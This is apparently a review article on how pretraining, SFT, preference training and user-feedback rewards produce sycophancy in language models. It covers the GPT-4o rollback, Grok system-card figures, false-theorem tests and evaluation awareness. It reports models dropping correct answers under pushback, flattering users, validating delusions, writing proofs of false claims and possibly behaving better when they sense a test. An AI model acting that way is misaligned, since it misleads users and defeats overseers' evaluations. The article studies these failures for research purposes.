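When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," every post-trained checkpoint capitulated more often than its base model at comparable levels of firmness. The base models mostly kept their answers, though Qwen2.5's often dropped loosely held ones. Post-trained models dropped 6 to 52% of their correct answers even on the 20% of questions where they held their answers most firmly. When the user's reply instead named a wrong answer, they switched on 61 to 100% of questions, and for most of them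 firmness made little difference. Qwen2.5 Instruct, however, switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

### Do base models give in?

Yao and colleagues studied five model families but could measure only three base models in conversation, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn and Tülu 3 shares its base with Llama 3.1.

Yao and colleagues also cite a result that seems to contradict theirs. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B dropped 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers when challenged. Yao and colleagues treat these as base models, but in that paper's results "base" means a model without Genadi and colleagues' intervention. The figures may well describe post-trained assistants, in which case the two results don't conflict.

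Huang and Cai (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 training histories. Each test presents a short moral account, inserts a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's own earlier answer, and has the user respond. They measure how often the model then changes the verdict and subtract how often it does so after a neutral remark. This correction matters because OLMo 3's 7B model changed 46% of verdicts after a neutral remark at the end of its first pretraining stage.

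In most training histories, capitulation appeared before post-training. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points. The effect reached 59 points early in the next stage, after Ai2 introduced data that included instructions. A "base" model may therefore have already trained on text that resembles an assistant's conversations. Such text doesn't fully explain capitulation, because Apertus 8B's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, but its capitulation stayed low until SFT.

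The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and Cai's main measure uses an opinion that names the opposite verdict, while Yao and colleagues base their claim about base models on objections that name no alternative. Yao and colleagues' Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time when the user named an alternative. In OLMo 3 7B, Huang and Cai found that "Are you sure?" had barely more effect than the neutral remark. Base models seem to follow a named alternative much more readily than a bare objection.

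### Broader measures of sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* reaches a different conclusion from Blank and colleagues about the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. It also covers Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. It finds that the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after the preference stage. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

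| Measure | OLMo 3: SFT, DPO, final | Tülu 3: SFT, DPO, final |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 60.5%, 63.8%, 67.9% | 50.9%, 45.1%, 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 79.6%, 81.8%, 93.5% | 84.8%, 92.0%, 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 83.9%, 87.9%, 86.8% | 74.5%, 73.7%, 74.0% |

DPO's effect on OLMo 3 looks so small here partly because of the rebuttals. A language model wrote them to argue for a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence or citations. They resemble the objections in Blank and colleagues' study that named a wrong answer, and DPO made no difference with those objections. SFT had already left OLMo 3 vulnerable to strong pressure, and DPO then made it more likely to give in to weak pressure as well.

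The 92% figure also understates how much the preference stage added to the model's leaning, because it is measured from zero. On the opinion test the model picks one of two sides, so a model with no leaning would score 50%. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% of the leaning the model showed after DPO.

OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions increased most, by 11.7 points, in the verifiable-reward stage. It is not obvious why checking for correct answers would reward this, and the study does not explain it. Blank and colleagues found almost no change in capitulation at the same stage, which is further evidence that the forms of sycophancy develop separately.

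The researchers also estimated how strongly each dataset activates an internal direction associated with sycophancy. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so the researchers conclude that most exposure to sycophancy comes from SFT. This comparison undervalues preference pairs because counting sycophantic examples does not account for which response is labeled as preferred. Blank and colleagues reduced capitulation from 38% to under 1% by reversing the labels, without changing the text.

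Average scores can hide changes in the preference stage too. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a released model would give in on under pressure, starting from its behaviour without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the SFT checkpoint removed 44% of the remaining prediction error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 85%. DPO therefore changed which questions Tülu 3 gives in on, even though it lowered average capitulation in the other studies. In the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, most of this pattern was already present after SFT, with the SFT checkpoint removing 92% of the error and the DPO checkpoint 93%.

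### What this means for blaming human raters

Human raters didn't choose the preferred responses in the two data subsets that raised OLMo 3's capitulation, so the increase can't be a direct result of raters rewarding agreement. In one subset, Ai2 assumed that the larger model's response was better, and in the other, GPT-4.1 chose. Developers who replace human votes with model-written pairs can therefore still end up with sycophantic models.

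Human preferences could still have contributed earlier, through the training of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges the same difficulty with SFT data, much of which came from frontier models that had gone through preference training. In the paper's first check of this, Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of human choices, activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data, but one dataset is not enough to settle the question.

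These experiments also don't rule out human-labelled data as a source of sycophancy, since they don't contradict Sharma and colleagues' findings about raters. Sycophancy may also be easier to find in human-labelled data. When Blank and colleagues applied their selection method to an older collection that includes the human-labelled HH-RLHF, the selected examples made the student more sycophantic than a random sample did. Individual examples in that collection carry a stronger signal than those in OLMo 3's delta-learning data.

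### Small models and short answers

Blank and colleagues retrained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the teachers' effect could differ in larger ones. Huang and Cai found that capitulation on factual claims rose from 13 to 23 points between the base and released versions of Tülu 3 8B, but fell from 23 to 15 in the 70B model. In single-turn tests by Yao and colleagues, however, a user's suggestion swayed Llama 3.1 about as much at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

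The choice of questions also limits the results. Most have a short list of possible answers, and Blank and colleagues' 1,000 questions come from the 7% of the original test that all 49 models got right. Yao and colleagues found that models facing a bare objection give up firmly held answers less often than less firmly held ones, so harder questions would probably produce more capitulation.

None of these tests let the model reason before answering, which is their most important gap for reasoning models. Blank and colleagues told their models to reply with only the answer and allowed ten tokens for the second reply. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* switched off SmolLM3's reasoning mode, and Huang and Cai left the reasoning block empty when they sampled replies from OLMo 3's reasoning version. A model that could recheck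 its work after an objection might defend a correct answer more often, or it might use the extra tokens to justify giving in.

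## Sycophancy and length in released models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, but like many reasoning models, it was trained with rewards for both correct answers and answers that users liked.

### User feedback as a reward in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

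OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

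A reward can lose this restraining effect even if nobody alters it. Suppose the primary reward scores a correcting answer 0.5 higher than an agreeing one, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.8 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correcting answer leads by

$$0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

With equal weights, the agreeing answer scores 0.15 higher, so training starts to favour agreement. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its weights or defined the primary signal.

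Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement most when they judge responses to their own prompts. OpenAI's diagnosis fits that conjecture but does not test it experimentally. The company called the diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs reward.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. In an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the testers.

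The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, their preferences can make a model more agreeable in training and then favor its release. Choosing between candidate versions this way also selects for human preference after training has finished, so a developer that trained only on verifiable rewards could still end up with a more flattering product by repeatedly releasing whichever version users liked best.

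OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try the model early for some releases. It planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. This would help if people come to resent flattery, but some users may stay satisfied for years with an assistant that agrees with them.

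### Grok before and after optimization for style

xAI's reasoning models offer a rough before-and-after comparison. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, xAI reused Grok 4's reinforcement learning infrastructure to optimize style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It used reasoning models as reward models for these qualities (xAI, *Grok 4.1*, 2025).

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) give results for three generations. The main test, which comes from Sharma and colleagues, measures prompt deference. For example, a user asks for the remaining element in sodium bicarbonate and suggests nitrogen.

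| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a misleading suggestion | 7% | 19% thinking, 23% non-thinking | 4% single-agent, 3% multi-agent |
| Response depends substantially on the user's stated belief | 36% | Not reported | 35% single-agent, 38% multi-agent |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% single-agent |

Sycophancy nearly tripled from Grok 4 to the thinking version of Grok 4.1, which is consistent with the new style rewards favouring agreement. The rate of dishonesty under pressure, which xAI measured with a separate test, MASK, also rose between these models, from 43% to 49%.

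However, Grok 4.1 differs from Grok 4 in more than its style rewards. Its post-training included human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders, and xAI does not specify how much each contributed. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt but does not say whether it used the same prompt for the Grok 4 figure. A different prompt could account for part of the increase.

xAI also trained Grok 4.1 to give less sycophantic responses and reports that this worked. That is hard to square with the table unless the comparison is with an earlier version of Grok 4.1 whose results xAI did not publish. In that case, the other changes raised sycophancy by more than the table shows, and the targeted training removed only part of the increase.

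For Grok 4.20, xAI used a language-model judge to identify responses that showed harmful tendencies, including sycophancy, and reduced their reward. It applied some penalties in environments designed to provoke the behaviour and others across several kinds of task. Grok 4.20 was less deferential than Grok 4, although xAI still trained it on both human and synthetic reward signals. A developer can apparently keep human feedback and still achieve a low score on this test.

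The second row of the table is less encouraging. For that test, xAI took real conversations, such as a question about UFO sightings, and made two versions of each in which the user held opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20's two responses differed substantially in more than a third of the pairs, about the same share as for Grok 4. Some of those differences may be appropriate, since a good reply to someone who believes in aliens need not match a good reply to a sceptic. Still, although the penalties greatly reduced changes to factual answers, they left this broader measure about the same.

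xAI's comparison for Grok 4.20 also leaves Grok 4.1 out of the first test. Anyone reading only that table would see a modest improvement from 7% to 4%, not a sharp rise followed by a larger fall.

### Results in more recent system cards

By August 2026, xAI was reporting far lower sycophancy rates from a different test. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives rates of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6 on an internal benchmark. This appears to be another test of prompt deference, because the benchmark presents the misleading claim alongside the question, although xAI describes the behaviour as abandoning a correct answer, which sounds like conversational capitulation.

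These rates can't be compared with the 4% for Grok 4.20, because xAI has not published the questions. They probably mean that the benchmark has become too easy. When a model fails only once in 10,000 attempts, the test can't measure much further progress. It also doesn't test how the model responds when someone argues back. xAI first offered Grok 4.6 through its API, coding tools and office software, before adding it to the consumer apps, where people are more likely to ask for personal advice.

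In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase ordinarily means someone who dampens other people's enthusiasm, so the remark points to the opposite fault from flattery. A test that counts only unwarranted agreement would not penalize needless discouragement.

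OpenAI's promise to evaluate sycophancy before release does not guarantee that it will publish a separate result. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the headings on health, hallucinations and alignment do not mention sycophancy, though they include deceptive interactions with users and mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users. Such conversations could well reveal harmful agreement, but a result reported under a broader heading is difficult to compare with the rates that other companies publish.

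### Does reasoning help a model resist?

A reasoning model can check a user's suggestion before answering, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 provide some evidence that this helps. The thinking version followed misleading suggestions 19% of the time and the non-thinking version 23%. xAI does not report the number of questions. The 4-point gap would be about twice the standard error with 1,000 independent questions for each version, but no larger than the standard error with 200.

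Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the difference between generations. The thinking version of Grok 4.1 was much more deferential than Grok 4, so reasoning before an answer did not offset whatever else had changed. The comparison also tests only the use of reasoning in a finished model. Determining whether reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards makes a model more resistant to sycophancy would require comparing versions trained with and without it.

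*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines how agreement develops in the reasoning of four models. An anchor is a sentence that strongly influences the conclusion. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sycophantic reasoning depended on a few such sentences, while correct reasoning spread the influence over more sentences. Most sycophantic anchors came between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning, so the model typically committed itself early and carried that commitment forward.

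This makes longer reasoning a less reliable safeguard than it might seem. If a model accepts a user's wrong suggestion early, most of its later reasoning may elaborate on the mistake instead of checking it. Consistent with this, sycophantic anchors tended to refer to the user and the answer choices, whereas correct ones used more terms from the subject.

Classifiers distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two classes, so it doesn't depend on how common each class is. A practical monitor would have a harder task, because it would first have to find the anchors, and sycophantic ones might be rare. If 10 of every 100 anchors were sycophantic, a classifier that was right about 80% of each kind would flag 8 sycophantic anchors and 18 correct ones, so fewer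 than a third of its warnings would be justified.

The finding shows where in a response sycophancy appears, but not which part of training caused it. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning a Llama model on text from DeepSeek-R1, without a reinforcement learning stage, so no preference reward acted on the distilled model directly. Its sycophancy could have come from Llama's pretraining, patterns in R1's text, or an interaction between the two.

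### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models catch errors in a user's request in mathematics, the subject where training on verifiable rewards might be expected to protect them best. A language model alters genuine theorems so that they are plausible but demonstrably false, and the model under test is asked to prove them. A language-model judge then decides whether the tested model caught the error or went along with it.

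In *BrokenMath*, a sycophantic model writes an entire argument for a false statement, whereas a wrong suggestion in a multiple-choice question affects only the letter chosen. The argument may convince a reader who lacks the time or knowledge to check every step. Prompting and fine-tuning on non-sycophantic examples can reduce the problem, but none of the methods tested in the paper eliminated it.

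One possible reason is that most mathematical training problems can be solved as stated. A model trained only on such problems would never be rewarded for rejecting the question. Microsoft AI's false-premise questions address this gap for factual claims.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the MathArena evaluation platform, describes a newer test called BrokenArXiv. Each month, its developers look for earlier claims, such as conjectures, that the main result of a new mathematics paper has refuted, rather than asking a language model to corrupt theorems. A human reviewer checks the candidates. The model under test can use computational tools and is prompted to "attempt to" prove the statement, which makes it easier for the model to report failure.

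A judge then sorts the response into four categories: the model claimed a proof, changed the statement, acknowledged a limitation, or rejected the claim. The middle two matter because a model that can't tell whether a conjecture is true may still be honest about what it has proved. A test with only two outcomes would have to count such a response as a success or a failure.

Neither test fully separates sycophancy from mathematical error. A model may "prove" a false claim because the user seemed to want a proof, or because it didn't notice the flaw. Mathematicians may have believed a refuted conjecture for years, so failing to reject it is hardly sycophantic. It would help to ask the same model in a separate conversation whether the claim is true, without requesting a proof. If the model rejects the claim there but offers a proof when asked for one, the request probably caused the false proof.

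### User votes and answer length

Users preferred Grok 4.1 even though it was more deferential than Grok 4. During a two-week trial in November 2025, xAI sent preliminary versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons, in which people chose the new model over the previous production model 64.78% of the time. GPT-4o's release also combined favourable user judgements with a sycophancy problem, but the Grok 4.1 votes do not show that users liked the sycophancy.

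The model also reached first place on LMArena, the later name for Chatbot Arena. The thinking version scored 1483 and the non-thinking version 1465, and the thinking version was 31 points ahead of the best model from another company. On this scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 31-point lead therefore means winning about 54% of comparisons, and the 18-point gap between the two Grok versions means winning about 53%. A fairly slight stylistic advantage could change the order at the top of the table.

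Style control is meant to remove such advantages. In a simple version for length alone, the vote depends on the models' strengths, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and on $z$, the relative difference in length between their answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z$$

The fitted value of $\gamma$ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. A win rate of 64.78% corresponds to log-odds of 0.61. If length accounted for a hypothetical 0.30 of that, the remaining advantage would correspond to a win rate of about 58%. xAI does not report answer lengths in its announcement or state whether the arena scores include style control, so nobody can calculate length's actual contribution from those figures.

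The correction can also remove too much, because it treats part of a longer answer's success as style even when the extra length is useful. Comparing rankings with and without the correction can show how closely votes follow length, but not whether voters were wrong to prefer longer answers.

Two sample exchanges that xAI published suggest that Grok 4.1 gives longer replies than the previous Grok to some prompts and shorter replies to others, which an average could hide. When a user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts, the previous Grok replies in about 54 words and Grok 4.1 in about 118. When a user asks what to visit in San Francisco, Grok 4.1's answer is clearly shorter, with fewer places and less detail about each.

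The reply about the cat also tells the user, "You gave them a good life", although the user said nothing about how they treated it. This praises the user without evidence, and a judge asked to reward empathy could easily score it above a more careful reply, though many people would consider it ordinary kindness and it does no obvious harm here. Baldo and colleagues' counselling model tended to respond similarly.

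### Why a release rarely points to one training stage

OpenAI and xAI each changed several things between versions. OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. In the GPT-4o update, each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but the company suspects that the combination made the model more sycophantic. Separate tests can't detect an effect that appears only when changes interact, and testing every combination of five changes would require 32 models. Outsiders can compare only the versions released before and after the changes.

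They also don't know how xAI combines its rewards, because the company lists the kinds it uses without their proportions or order. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of 0 for disclosure of its main sources of usage data for training. That gap matters here because the thumbs ratings, which OpenAI suspected of causing sycophancy, were usage data.

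Sycophancy can change without training. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by editing the system prompt, which it expected to mitigate much of the harm. The effect of a prompt also varies between models. When xAI added system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with harmful requests in 32% of its audit scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to better instruction following. If a model follows its system prompt more closely, its sycophancy may vary with the prompt even though its weights stay the same.

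Memory also complicates comparisons. OpenAI found that stored information about users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with user profiles suggests that lab tests without memory may show less sycophancy than people encounter in a product that remembers them.

Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested, because Sharma and colleagues' questions have been public since 2023 and real users rarely send a factual question with a wrong answer attached. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. A high score means that signs inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made.

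Anthropic discloses these rates, but cheema argues that the company says little about whether awareness improves or worsens the model's behaviour, or by how much. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured sycophancy could fall while its behaviour with users stays the same. xAI found that Grok models mentioned being evaluated in 8 to 10% of its audits, but this measure misses any awareness the models did not state.
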